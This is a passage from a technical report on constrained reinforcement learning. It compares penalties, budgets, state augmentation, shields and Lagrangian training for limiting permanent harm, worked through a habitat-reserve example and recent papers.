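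With that number in the state, the designer can penalize only the excess. Suppose that losing the first plot carries no penalty and losing each further plot carries a penalty of q. Once the agent has lost a plot, another fast job earns 4 more than a slow one but adds an average penalty of q/2. If q is above 8, the best policy is to work fast until a plot is lost and slowly after that, for an average reward of 31.5. The same policy is best under an almost-sure limit of one plot. Every q above 8 gives this behaviour, so the designer doesn't need to find an exact value.

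So a penalty can have the same effect as a strict budget if it applies to harm beyond the budget and is large enough for the probability of that harm. If a fast job destroyed a plot only once in a thousand times, q would have to be above 4,000 to stop the agent from taking that chance after its first loss. For any finite q, the agent will accept a small enough risk of exceeding the budget, whereas an almost-sure limit rules out all such risks.

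Requirements such as "always be able to return to the start" cause a different problem. As described earlier, a reward can express this requirement in a single known environment but not in all environments at once, because a reward depends on the state and the action, while the ability to return depends on what would happen next. Entering a room is harmless if its door opens from both sides but traps the agent if the door locks behind it, and the reward for entering is the same either way. Skalse and Abate sketch a remedy, which they did not build or test. The agent would separately learn how well it could get back to the start from each state, and would receive little or no reward for entering states from which it couldn't.

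### The case for limits and the case for penalties

Ray and colleagues argue for constraints on practical grounds. A designer can't work out the right penalty from a safety requirement alone. "Lose no more than one plot per run" doesn't specify a penalty of 8, or the range from 6 to 10 that works when the jobs differ. The designer has to pick a penalty, train an agent and check how it behaves. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that a fixed penalty does not limit harm during training, even if it leads to a safe policy in the end. They cite work by Achiam and colleagues (2017), Pham and colleagues (2018) and Dalal and colleagues (2018) as examples of both problems.

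The complaint about guessing penalties is strong, because a designer who searches for a good penalty by trial and error will train the agent to do damage in every trial where the penalty is too low. The complaint about training also applies to constraints. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but doesn't provide a way to stay within the limits while learning. Their claim that constraints solve the problem assumes that some algorithm also keeps the agent within those limits throughout training.

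They also argue that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the hazard further doesn't make the system usefully safer. A budget can be set at that point, but a penalty has no equivalent setting. With a penalty above 8, the agent in the four-job case avoids the last plot just as it avoids the others, even if the reserve can easily lose one.

This argument is more convincing for some harms than for others. A robot that keeps two metres away from people may be no safer at three. But if every plot has some value to the animals that live there, losing fewer is always better, and a budget gives the agent no reason to save what it is allowed to destroy. Suppose fast work earned only 0.01 more per job than slow work. The best policy under an average limit of one plot would still do two jobs fast, destroying one plot on average for an extra reward of 0.02. Even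 a small penalty would prevent this.

The standard objection to hard limits is that they can forbid useful acts. In the example Krakovna and colleagues describe, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible acts rules this out, but an agent with a penalty can still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty. A limit can also be impossible to meet. If even slow work destroyed some habitat, no policy would satisfy a budget of zero, while a penalty would still favour the least damaging policies.

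The omelette example is a good argument against banning all irreversible acts, but a weaker one against budgets in general. A budget of three broken eggs permits an omelette, and so does a cost that counts broken vases but not eggs. Ray and colleagues also object to a total ban, so the disagreement is about what the designer can be expected to know. A designer who can list the harms and say how much of each is tolerable should use a budget. Without such a list, there is nothing to count against a budget, and a penalty on irreversible change in general at least lets the agent weigh the change against its task.

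A designer can use both. In the reserve, the designer could combine an average limit of one destroyed plot with a penalty of 2 per plot. The agent would then work fast only where that earned at least 1 more than working slowly. It would still use its whole budget in the original case, where fast work earns 4 more, but it would not destroy a plot to gain 0.02. The penalty could be a rough guess, because the budget limits the damage if it is too low.

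### A comparison on language-model agents

In October 2026, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues at Apple and Oxford compared many of these designs under the same training procedure in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained Qwen3.5 language models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters to finish tasks within budgets that varied from run to run. One set of tasks came from AppWorld, where the agent handles everyday requests by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. Its budgets limited either steps, calls to the apps, or tokens (the pieces of text that the model generates). The other set came from BabyAI, a grid world that the agent explores through text, with a budget of turns.

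The prompt stated the total budget, and the agent received an update on the remaining budget after each step. A run scored 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it failed. Ten reward designs adjusted this score for spending in different ways, and an eleventh, included for comparison, rewarded only success. The table covers eight of the ten designs that adjusted for spending. Its last column shows how far each design's rate of success within the budget fell, on average, below the highest rate of any design.

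| Reward design | What a successful run earns | Average shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off: the run stops at the budget | 1 if it finishes in time | 7.56 |
| No reward for overspending | 1 within budget, 0 over it | 3.33 |
| Fixed negative reward for overspending | 1 within budget, −1 over it | 6.00 |
| Linear charge from the first step | Falls from 1 to 1/2 at the budget and 0 at twice the budget | 3.75 |
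| Linear charge on the excess | 1 within budget, falling to 1/2 at twice the budget | 14.01 |
| Smooth charge on the excess | 1 within budget, falling gradually towards 0 | 3.82 |
| Learned price for overspending | 1 within budget, 1 minus the price over it | 7.46 |
| Learned price plus linear charge on the excess | As above, minus up to a further 1/2 | 2.92 |

Each of the better designs clearly improved on just stating the budget in the prompt. Before this training, the larger model completed only 37% of AppWorld tasks within 36 steps, and the smaller one 19%. Agents trained on three of the better designs also adapted to their budget, making about 1.9 app calls per step when they had 10 steps and 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. Agents trained on success alone made about one call per step whatever the budget.

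The linear penalty from the first step did well, although it resembles the fixed penalty that failed in the four-job case. Unlike the fixed penalty, it depends on the budget. Lamb and colleagues penalize the agent in proportion to the fraction of the budget it has used, so the penalty per step is 0.05 when the budget is 10 steps and about 0.017 when it is 29. The agent therefore faces a larger penalty per step when its budget is smaller, and it can see what the budget is.

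The linear penalty on the excess came last by a wide margin, likely because it is too weak. An agent that completes the task at twice the budget still earns 1/2, while one that stops in time without completing it earns 0, so exceeding the budget earns more reward whenever it leads to success. In the four-job case, too, a penalty on the excess has to be above 8 to have any effect.

The learned penalty has a separate multiplier for each budget. The multiplier rises when more than 5% of runs at that budget go over it, and falls when fewer do. Separate multipliers prevent an agent from exceeding tight budgets and compensating on generous ones, which a limit on the average over all runs would allow. On its own, the learned penalty performed about as badly as the hard cut-off. Training compares eight attempts at the same task under the same budget and reinforces what the better attempts did. If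 all eight exceed the budget, the learned penalty lowers their scores equally and doesn't change the comparison. Adding a penalty that grows with the excess makes training favor the attempts that exceeded the budget least, and this combination had the smallest shortfall of all.

Staying within budget and succeeding within it turned out to be different goals. Agents given a fixed negative reward for overspending generally stayed within budget most often, but they succeeded less often than agents that merely earned nothing for overspending. Lamb and colleagues suggest that such a strong penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit. They capped the learned penalties so that a success over budget never counted for less than a failure within it. That ranking makes sense when the budget limits tokens, but when it limits plots of habitat, people might well prefer an unfinished job to one that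 goes over budget. The fixed negative reward then ranks the outcomes better.

The ranking is tentative because most of the comparisons used a single training run per design, all the models came from one family, and the best four designs in the table are within one percentage point of each other. More importantly for this report, steps, calls and tokens are resources, and using too many of them wastes money and time but does no lasting damage.

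The hard cut-off and the rule that overspending earns nothing both reward only success within the budget, but they differ in whether a training run may continue after the budget is gone. Allowing runs to continue reduced the average shortfall from 7.56 to 3.33 points. Lamb and colleagues explain that an agent learns from its overspending when it can compare those runs with successful ones, whereas after a cut-off it never finds out what overspending leads to. Overspending in a simulator does no real harm, but in a real reserve the agent would have to destroy plots beyond its budget to learn the same lesson.

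None of the designs produced agents that always kept to their budgets. The cap on the learned prices also means that training can't guarantee the 5% target, because a price stops rising at its cap even if the agent still overspends too often. Lamb and colleagues conclude that if a budget is strict, something outside the agent still has to cut the agent off.

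## How can an agent be kept within its budget on every run?

Doing two jobs fast and then two slowly earns 10 + 10 + 6 + 6 = 32 and meets the expected-cost limit, but it exceeds the budget in a quarter of runs because the agent does the second job fast even when the first has already used up the budget.

As the comparison of limits showed, an agent that can see its remaining budget can avoid this by working fast until it loses a plot and slowly from then on. A fast job loses a plot half the time, so the agent does the first job fast in every run, the second in half of runs, the third in a quarter and the fourth in an eighth. It therefore does 1.875 fast jobs on average, each worth 4 more than a slow one, for an average reward of 24 + 4 × 1.875 = 31.5.

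The guarantee reduces reward by half a unit because it leaves some of the budget unused on average. In one run out of sixteen, all four fast jobs go well and the agent loses no plots, so its average loss is only 15/16 of a plot. At the optimal multiplier of 8 per plot, the unused 1/16 is worth 0.5 units of reward.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

To follow this plan, the agent needs its remaining budget, z, which the original state leaves out. State augmentation adds z to the state. The designer sets z to B at the start of the run, and the environment subtracts the cost of each step from it. If a step costs more than the agent has left, z falls below zero and stays there for the rest of the run, because costs are never negative. The designer also changes the reward so that a step that leaves z below zero is worse than anything else that could happen.

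This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one. The next value of z depends only on its current value and the cost of the current step, so the enlarged state still contains everything about the past that affects the future. Working backwards from the last step therefore finds the best policy, which it fails to do under a limit on the average.

In the four-job case, let V(k, z) be the best average reward from the last k jobs when the agent can still afford to lose z plots. With z = 0, every job has to be slow, so V(k, 0) = 6k. Otherwise the agent compares two options:

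fast: 10 + ½ V(k − 1, z) + ½ V(k − 1, z − 1)

slow: 6 + V(k − 1, z)

Filling in the table from one job upwards gives the following values.

| Jobs left | No plots left in the budget | One plot | Two plots | Three plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 18 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| 4 | 24 | 31.5 | 37 | 39.5 |

With four jobs and one plot left, working fast is worth 10 + 12.5 + 9 = 31.5 and working slowly is worth 6 + 25 = 31. Working fast is better whenever the agent has any budget left. The bottom row shows that increasing the budget from one plot to two adds 5.5 to the average reward, and a third plot adds another 2.5.

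*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), short for "safety augmented", implements this method as a wrapper, a piece of code that sits between the agent and its environment. The wrapper tracks z and changes the reward but leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. If the designer discounts costs, the wrapper also divides z by the discount factor after each subtraction, so that the same rule applies at every step. Costs are undiscounted in all the paper's experiments, which is also the right choice for permanent harm.

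In the ideal version, any step with z below zero gets a reward of minus infinity. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy for this problem has a finite average return, it is also the best policy under the almost-sure limit. Any chance of overspending, however small, would make the average return minus infinity, so a policy with a finite average never overspends. For policies that never overspend, the changed reward equals the original.

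Learning algorithms can't handle infinite rewards, so in practice the wrapper uses a large finite penalty, n, which makes the guarantee approximate. Under fairly mild conditions, the value of the best policy approaches the optimal value under an infinite penalty as n grows. But for any given n, the agent will still accept a small enough risk of overspending, as it would with any finite penalty on the excess.

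Making n very large isn't a good solution either. In one experiment, the agent balanced a double pendulum, and each step had a task cost between 0 and 1 (the paper minimises cost instead of maximising reward). Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with outlying harm, but some such runs returned when n was raised to 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems in training.

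### What happened when people tried it

The clearest results come from a simulated pendulum that the agent must swing upright while limiting the time spent near an unsafe angle. With a budget of 30, the wrapped versions of three standard learning algorithms stayed within the budget on every test run. Versions of the same algorithms that adjusted a multiplier exceeded the budget on some runs, as did constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the limit on average cost into each policy update.

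However, Sootla and colleagues tested policies on 100 runs, which can't establish that a policy stays within its budget "with probability one", a claim about all possible runs. A policy that exceeds its budget once in a thousand runs would pass such a test nine times out of ten. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained policy stays within budget either, because it applies to the best policy and training only finds an approximation to it.

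A few runs of the wrapped agents went over budget in Safety Gym, a harder test on simulated robots with dozens of sensor readings. The multiplier methods and CPO did the task better on average but regularly exceeded the budget. The wrapped agents' average was lower mainly because in a few runs the agent seemed to put safety ahead of the task. A CVaR limit on the worst 1% of runs failed on a robot-arm task and came fairly close to the wrapper in Safety Gym, but it too could leave many outlying runs.

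Sootla and colleagues also tested the method with each part removed, one at a time. Without the changed reward, the double-pendulum agent behaved much like one with no constraint. Without z in the state, the agent stayed well below its budget and did the task much worse, like the four-job agent that can't see its losses. Removing z hardly mattered in the swing-up task, because every run started from nearly the same position and used up the budget in much the same way. A designer who tested only on that task could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't need to see its budget.

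Because the budget is the starting value of z, one policy can work for many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained agents with a budget of 60 and then ran them with budgets of 40 and 80. These agents did about as well as agents trained for those budgets, apart from some outlying runs. Agents trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within their limits more reliably than those trained only on 60.

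This is useful when harm is permanent, because the designer can start each run with whatever budget the previous runs left. The policy still plans only to the end of the current run, so it uses the budget freely until it runs out. In the reserve, with a budget of 100 plots for 1,000 runs, this doesn't lower the average reward, which is 24.8 either way, because each lost plot adds 8 to the reward whenever the agent loses it. If speed were worth more in later runs, the agent would waste its budget on the early ones. To prevent this, the designer would have to train it on the whole period as one long run.

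### Simmer and the crossing paths

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by much the same team, illustrates why an agent needs to track its remaining budget. A robot has to cross a hazardous area and uses up some of its budget for each moment it spends there. Two paths lead to the goal, and they cross on the way. Either path keeps the robot within its budget, but switching from one to the other at the crossing can exceed it. The robot therefore needs to know which path it arrived on, and it can tell this from its remaining budget but not from its position.

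They use this example to argue that the remaining budget is often crucial even when the limit applies only to the average. This seems to conflict with the result that, in the discounted case, for any policy with memory there is a policy that uses only the current state and has the same average reward and cost. In theory, the robot could meet the average limit by choosing its exit at random with the right probabilities, although some runs would exceed it. The example therefore supports the use of memory more strongly when the limit applies to every run. Under an average limit, memory may still make a good policy easier to learn.

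This paper's method, Simmer, trains the agent with a strict starting budget at first, then raises it in stages to the target. In one version, a controller like those used in industrial process control measures the gap between the scheduled budget and the harm in the latest round of training. It then changes the next budget by an amount proportional to that gap, plus an amount proportional to the sum of recent gaps. In another version, a small learning program chooses whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. Its reward is 2 for lowering the budget when harm is well above it or raising the budget when harm is well below it, and −1 for moving the budget in the wrong direction.

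Sootla and colleagues report that this can reduce violations during training under both kinds of limit. They justify it by observing that stricter budgets usually went with smaller bursts of harm in their experiments, but they offer no theorem. They also assume that the agent can do its task at every budget on the schedule.

### Why the agent needs its total, and needs nothing more

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule for deciding which actions are allowed must take the remaining budget into account. In the proof, an agent with a budget of 1 first chooses between an action that costs 0 and one that costs 1, and both lead to the same state. A risky action in that state costs 1, so the agent may take it only if its first action cost 0. A rule that looks only at the current state and action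 gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

In the method of Milosevic and colleagues, each violation lowers the probability that the agent "survives" to collect later rewards, and the agent keeps no running total. They designed the method for limits such as the load on a walker's joints, where a violation means that something is wrong now and there is no allowance to use up. They prove that the probability of survival can stay the same while the expected total cost grows without bound. Suppose the agent takes a destructive action in one run out of ten, and destroying ten plots is enough to bring its chance of survival in that run close to zero. The agent then survives about 90% of the time, whether the action destroys ten plots or ten thousand.

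McMahan and Zhu call a limit on the running total of costs an anytime constraint. They explain that a policy that ignores past costs can do badly under one, because it must either act so cautiously that it earns little reward or risk breaking the limit. Suppose the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does, and on the second step the agent can accept a cost of 1 for a reward of 1,000. With a budget of 1, a policy that ignores the first cost must always refuse, so it earns nothing. If the policy takes the first cost into account, it can accept whenever that cost was 0, which earns 500 on average. The gap grows in proportion to the reward, so it can be arbitrarily large.

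The agent only needs to remember the total. Two histories that lead to the same state with the same total leave the agent with the same options and risks, so it can treat them alike. This saves a lot of work, because twenty fast jobs can produce more than a million sequences of losses but only 21 totals.

An agent that must stay within its budget on every run also doesn't need to randomise. If a policy never exceeds the budget, every action it might choose at random must be safe, so the agent can always pick the one with the highest expected reward without doing worse. This argument fails if the limit applies only to the average, because a random choice can then balance an action that exceeds the budget against one that stays below it.

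The procedure in McMahan and Zhu removes unsafe actions instead of penalising them. It starts from the first state with a total cost of zero and lists every pair of state and total cost that the agent can reach. It allows an action only if the action's worst possible cost still fits within the budget. It then works backwards through the list to find the best policy. If no policy is safe, it reports that the problem is infeasible.

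The backward pass is necessary because an action can fit within the budget now and still lead to a dead end. Suppose the only road to the fourth job crosses a plot, so the agent will destroy exactly one plot there whether it works fast or slowly. If the budget is one plot, doing the first job fast would leave the agent with no budget for the fourth job half the time. The agent has to do the first three jobs slowly and save its budget for the last, which it can then do fast, for a total of 28. Dead ends don't occur if every state offers an action that uses none of the budget, as working slowly does in the original example.

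A designer can avoid dead ends by calculating the smallest sufficient budget for each state. For each action, the designer adds the cost of each possible outcome to the smallest budget needed afterwards, and takes the largest total. The smallest of these totals across all actions is the budget needed now. In the road example, that budget is one plot before each of the four jobs. The agent then avoids any action that could leave it with less than it will need. According to McMahan and Zhu, Castellano and colleagues (2022) focus on computing these minimum budgets for binary costs, where each step either does damage or doesn't.

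With binary damage and one budget, the total damage is a whole number no greater than the number of steps, so the calculation of the best policy stays small. McMahan and Zhu object that knowing the minimal budget doesn't generally make the best policy easy to find, since the problem is NP-hard even with a budget of 1, but that difficulty arises when costs have many different sizes.

### When the calculation becomes too large

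The computing time depends on how many different totals the agent could face. McMahan and Zhu show that it is at most proportional to T × S² × A × n × D, for T steps, S states, A actions, n possible costs per action and D possible totals. If harm comes in whole plots, D is at most B + 1. But if successive jobs could destroy 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on square metres, every combination of losses would give a different total, and D could double with each job.

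The problem is therefore tractable when costs need only a few digits. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of budgets is fixed and the number of bits in each cost grows no faster than the logarithm of the size of the problem. Counts of plots, vases or deleted files easily meet the limit on bits, but costs measured to many decimal places may not. In a test with random costs between 0 and 1, the exact method took about a minute for a run of only fifteen steps.

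McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of a small unit, which leaves far fewer possible cost totals to track. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget, but it may overspend by up to a chosen amount ε. With ε set to a tenth of the budget, solving a hundred-step problem took about two seconds. The method is efficient as long as no single cost is enormous compared with the budget.

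When harm is permanent, even a small overspend may be unacceptable. The designer can then give the rounding method a budget of B − ε, so that the overspend still fits within B. But the policy is then only guaranteed to earn as much as the best policy for the smaller budget, which can be far less. In the four-job example, the best policy's earnings drop from 31.5 to 24 when the budget falls just short of one plot. McMahan and Zhu found little loss in their own tests, where costs varied continuously. The trick works less well when harm is counted in whole plots, but with so few possible totals the exact method is fast anyway.

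With two or more budgets, finding any policy that respects them all is NP-hard, even if the agent accepts a lower reward. So no efficient method can guarantee a reward within any fixed amount or percentage of the best, unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently. Suppose the agent has to do each job in one of two reserves, each job destroys a known area that is the same in either reserve, and each reserve can lose at most half the total area the jobs destroy. The agent can stay within both budgets only if the jobs can be split into two groups that do equal damage, and finding such a split is a well-known NP-hard problem.

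### Checking each action against what is left

Some methods leave the reward unchanged and block actions that the remaining budget doesn't cover. Whether this keeps every run within budget depends on what quantity these methods compare with the budget.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, first ignore reward and compute the lowest possible expected future cost after each action in each state. An agent with a remaining budget of δ may take an action only if this cost is at most δ, and it looks for the highest-reward policy that follows this rule. They call this budget-conditioned reachability. Because the check doesn't depend on the reward, training avoids the instability of adjusting a policy and a multiplier against each other.

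If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, subtracting each cost from δ keeps the agent within its budget. Brahmanage and Kumar point out that when outcomes are random, this no longer keeps even the average cost within budget. In the reserve, with a budget of half a plot, a fast job passes the check because it costs half a plot on average and the agent can work slowly afterwards. If the job goes well, the remaining budget is still half a plot, so the next fast job passes too. The agent therefore works fast until it loses a plot, and its average loss is 15/16 of a plot, nearly twice the budget.

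Their solution is to update the budget differently:

δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a))/γ

Here Q(s, a) is the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in state s, and V(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the new state s′. The agent's new budget is V(s′) plus whatever margin it had before. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that an agent following this rule always has an allowed action, and that every policy that passes the checks meets the limit on the expected total cost.

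In the reserve, with no discounting and a budget of one plot, the rule deducts half a plot for each fast job, whether or not the job destroyed anything. After two fast jobs the budget is zero, and the agent does the other two slowly. It earns 32 and loses two plots in a quarter of runs, the same as the policy at the start of this section. Because the rule deducts expected damage, it keeps average damage within the budget but can't respond when the actual damage is worse.

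Brahmanage and Kumar tested their method on 38 benchmark tasks, with agents that learned only from recorded data. Average costs were 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit in the three groups of tasks. On one task, PointButton1, the average was 79% of the limit but the reported spread was 210%, which is possible only if some tests went far over. That is acceptable if the limit applies to the average, but a reserve can't recover the excess from a bad run.

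*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* sets a limit on the next step by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left. In its driving experiments, a further factor lowers this limit in dense or quickly changing traffic. If the policy's proposed action would use more of the budget than the limit allows, a shield (a program that checks actions before the agent takes them) replaces it with a safer one.

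The paper proves that the total stays within the budget if the step limits add up to no more than the budget, apart from a small numerical slack, but the limits often add up to more. For example, if the agent has a budget of one plot and uses none of it on its first three jobs, the limits for the four jobs are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which add up to more than 2. The total still stays within the budget because each step's limit is never more than the remaining budget.

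An even split suits harm that builds up gradually, but it is wasteful when harm comes in whole units. If the shield checks the worst harm a fast job could do, it blocks fast work on the first three jobs, because losing a plot would exceed their limits. Only the fourth job can be fast, so the agent earns 28, no more than an agent that can't see its losses.

In four driving simulations, the shield cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069 without any change to the trained policy. The comparison was with the same policy unshielded, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from tracking the budget and how much a fixed limit would have achieved. Crashes can still happen within the limit because the shield's cost measures closeness to other vehicles rather than collisions.

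The crudest check is to end the run once the agent exceeds its budget, as in the formulation by Chen and colleagues mentioned earlier. That formulation is one of several that extend "bandits with knapsacks", a simpler problem in which repeated choices use up a limited supply. Suppose the four-job run ends when the agent loses a second plot, and the agent still receives the reward for the job that destroyed it. Ending the run has no effect after the last job, so the agent always works fast on that job. The best policy earns 35 on average and exceeds the budget in 7 runs out of 16. Ending the run limits how far the agent can exceed the budget, but it doesn't give the agent enough reason to stay within it.

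### Where the guarantee fails

Every extra budget adds another number to the state, and the agent has to learn how to act for every combination of values. Sootla and colleagues don't address problems with several constraints. They say that multiplier methods, which leave the state unchanged, can learn from less data. They also leave open how to keep the agent from exceeding its budget while it is still learning, which McMahan and Zhu list as an open question.

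The guarantee also depends on measuring harm correctly and in time. Suppose the sensor in the reserve misses one destroyed plot in ten. An agent that works fast until it detects a loss will sometimes miss its first loss and keep working fast, so it will lose two or more plots in about 7% of runs. Similarly, if a plot dies only a week after the machine drives over it, the agent may do several more fast jobs before it learns that it has used up its budget. The designer could immediately deduct one plot from the budget for each fast job and refund it if the plot survives. That restores the guarantee, but the agent does fewer jobs fast.

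The hardest case is harm that the agent can't avoid. Suppose each slow job also has a 1% chance of destroying a plot. Four slow jobs would then destroy two or more plots in only about 6 runs out of 10,000, but no policy could guarantee losing at most one. The procedure in McMahan and Zhu would report that the problem is infeasible. The Sauté wrapper with a finite penalty would still produce a policy, but wouldn't indicate that the limit is impossible to guarantee.

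Raising the budget doesn't help much. With a budget of two or three plots, the problem is still infeasible, because every job might destroy a plot. With a budget of four, every policy stays within it, so the agent works fast throughout and loses two plots on average. A designer could instead accept a small probability of an overrun, or allow the agent to stop work once it has lost a plot, provided that stopping does no harm. If the agent can stop and has a budget of one plot, the best policy is to do three jobs slowly and the last one fast, stopping at the first loss. This policy earns about 27.5 and never loses more than one plot.

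## How much harm is done while the agent is still learning?

An agent that knows which actions destroy habitat can keep to its budget from the first run, but an agent in training has to learn this, usually by permanently destroying some habitat. Most of the guarantees so far concern the policy that training is supposed to produce. The harm done during training depends on the algorithm, and the most common algorithms, which adjust a multiplier, tend to go over budget at first.

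### A price that starts at zero

After run k, the algorithm compares the run's cost C_k with the budget and moves the multiplier λ, the price per unit of cost:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(C_k − B))

The penalty weight never goes below zero, and the step size η sets how much it changes at each update. In practice, algorithms average the harm over a batch of runs, because the harm in any one run depends partly on chance.

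In the four-job case, let the step size be 0.04 and the starting price be zero. Let C_k be the average number of plots that the current policy destroys, so that chance doesn't affect the result. Suppose also that the agent switches at once to the best policy for the current price. This is generous, since a real agent needs many runs to learn that policy.

While the penalty on lost plots is below 8, the agent does all four jobs fast and loses two plots per run, one more than the budget allows. Each run therefore raises the penalty by 0.04, so it takes 200 runs to reach 8. By then the agent has destroyed 400 plots, when the budget allowed 200.

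At a penalty of exactly 8, all policies tie. If the agent breaks the tie by working fast, it loses two plots and the penalty rises to 8.04. It then does the next run slowly and loses none, so the penalty falls back to 8 and the cycle repeats forever. The agent loses an average of one plot per run, which is exactly the budget, but half of the runs go over it.

With a step size of 0.4, the climb takes only 20 runs and the agent loses 20 plots beyond the budget, but the alternation remains. If the designer instead starts the price too high, at 20, the agent works slowly for 300 runs while the price falls to 8. It loses no plots in that time but earns 8 less reward per run than the best policy under the budget. Starting too high is the better mistake when harm is permanent, and the designer only needs a number that is surely above the right price. As with any severe penalty, though, a real agent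 may learn nothing useful while the price is that high.

### Signed violation and total excess

Two common measures add up how far training went over budget. The signed violation is the sum of C_k − B over all runs, so a run below the budget subtracts from it. The total excess is the same sum, but with runs below the budget counted as zero.

| Runs so far | Plots lost | Signed violation | Signed violation per run | Total excess |
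|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 | 0.2 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 200 | 0.02 | 5,100 |

The signed violation stops growing once the price reaches 8, so its average per run tends to zero, but the total excess keeps growing by half a plot per run. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) gives the general version. If the cost alternates between ε above and ε below the budget, the signed sum never exceeds ε, while the excess after T rounds is εT/2.

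Whenever the agent works slowly for a run, the signed violation falls by one, just as it would if a plot had grown back, so it is the wrong measure for permanent harm. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) object to signed measures for the same reason in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe overruns may do irreversible harm, in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*.

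The total excess is incomplete too, because it excludes the plots lost within the budget. The excess is the number that matters if every run takes place in a different reserve and each reserve can bear the loss of one plot. But if all the runs take place in one reserve, the total loss of 10,200 plots also matters.

### What recent theorems bound

The update rule itself explains why so many theorems are about the signed violation. Each run raises the price by at least η(C_k − B), so after K runs

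Σ(C_k − B) ≤ (final price − starting price)/η.

In the four-job case the right side is 8/0.04, or 200. A proof that the Lagrange multiplier stays bounded therefore needs little extra work to bound the signed violation too. If the designer plans K runs and makes the step size proportional to 1/√K, the bound grows in proportion to √K, so the bound on the average signed violation per run shrinks towards zero as K grows.

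Several results from 2026 measure constraint violation in a way that lets careful runs offset harmful ones. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds the average violation and counts it as zero if it is negative. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) does the same with the sum. Both discard negative values only after adding up the runs.

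Yu and colleagues also bound a signed violation in their result on long-run averages, although their algorithm has no multiplier. The algorithm includes the running violation in the state, and the larger that violation already is, the more it penalizes the agent for adding to it. They prove that after T steps both the lost reward and the signed violation are at most of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate for both at once. This is a strong result for their wireless transmitter, because short delays lower the average delay. In the reserve, a signed bound would let the agent offset destroyed plots by working slowly later.

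Bounds on the total excess are harder to get with a multiplier. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that methods based on linear programming already had such bounds but multiplier methods did not, because their individual policies alternate between exceeding the limit and staying under it. A linear programme finds the right mixture of fast and slow work directly. But practitioners prefer multiplier methods for large problems, where they need much less computation.

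Müller and colleagues were the first to prove that an efficient algorithm for adjusting a policy and a multiplier together can make the average excess per run tend to zero in an unknown environment. Their algorithm gives the policy a small extra reward for acting randomly and shrinks the multiplier slightly at every step, so that the problem has a single solution for training to converge to.

In the four-job case, a suitable bonus makes the agent do each job fast with probability 1/(1 + e^(λ/2 − 4)). That is 62% at a penalty λ of 7, 50% at 8 and 38% at 9, so the agent no longer alternates between doing all jobs fast and all jobs slowly. The penalty rises gradually and settles at 8, where the agent loses one plot on average. While the penalty is rising, every run is still over budget, by almost a full plot at first and by less and less later. The total excess therefore equals the signed violation,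 and neither passes 200.

But the guarantee is weak. Müller and colleagues proved a bound on the total excess that, according to Zuo and colleagues, grows like T^0.93 after T runs. The bound on the average excess per run therefore falls so slowly that halving it takes about 20,000 times as many runs. Actual training may do far better than the bound.

FlexDOME, an algorithm by Zuo and colleagues, adds a safety margin by aiming below the budget at first and moving closer to it as its estimates improve. In the reserve, it might aim for half a plot per run in the early runs and nearly one plot later. Earlier methods also used margins, but those only needed to cover the errors in total. FlexDOME shrinks its margin slowly enough to cover the expected error in each run, so the overruns add up to a nearly constant amount no matter how long training lasts. That total can still be large, because it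 depends on the number of states and actions and the length of a run. The drawback is that the bound on lost reward grows like T^(5/6), compared with √T for some methods that exceed the budget by more.

Another approach is to let the price rise but not fall. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* includes an extension of this type.

The main theorem of this 2026 paper lets careful runs offset harmful ones. The extension rules that out, partly by adding up only the estimated overruns when it updates the penalty weight. In the four-job case, a penalty weight that could only rise would reach 8.04 after 201 runs and stay there. The agent would then work slowly forever and earn a reward of 24 per run instead of 32, and the total excess would stay at 201 plots. The actual algorithm is more elaborate and also has a bound on lost reward.

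In the problem Pandit and colleagues study, a supervisor picks one of several ready-made controllers before each run. Instead of accumulating a price, their algorithm computes a new one each time from its current estimates. The price is zero if the estimated cost is within the budget, and otherwise just high enough to bring the estimated cost down to the budget. If the cost would jump past the budget at that price, the algorithm mixes the policies on either side of the jump. In the four-job case, it would toss a coin between all fast and all slow at a price of 8, meeting the average limit as soon as its estimates were right.

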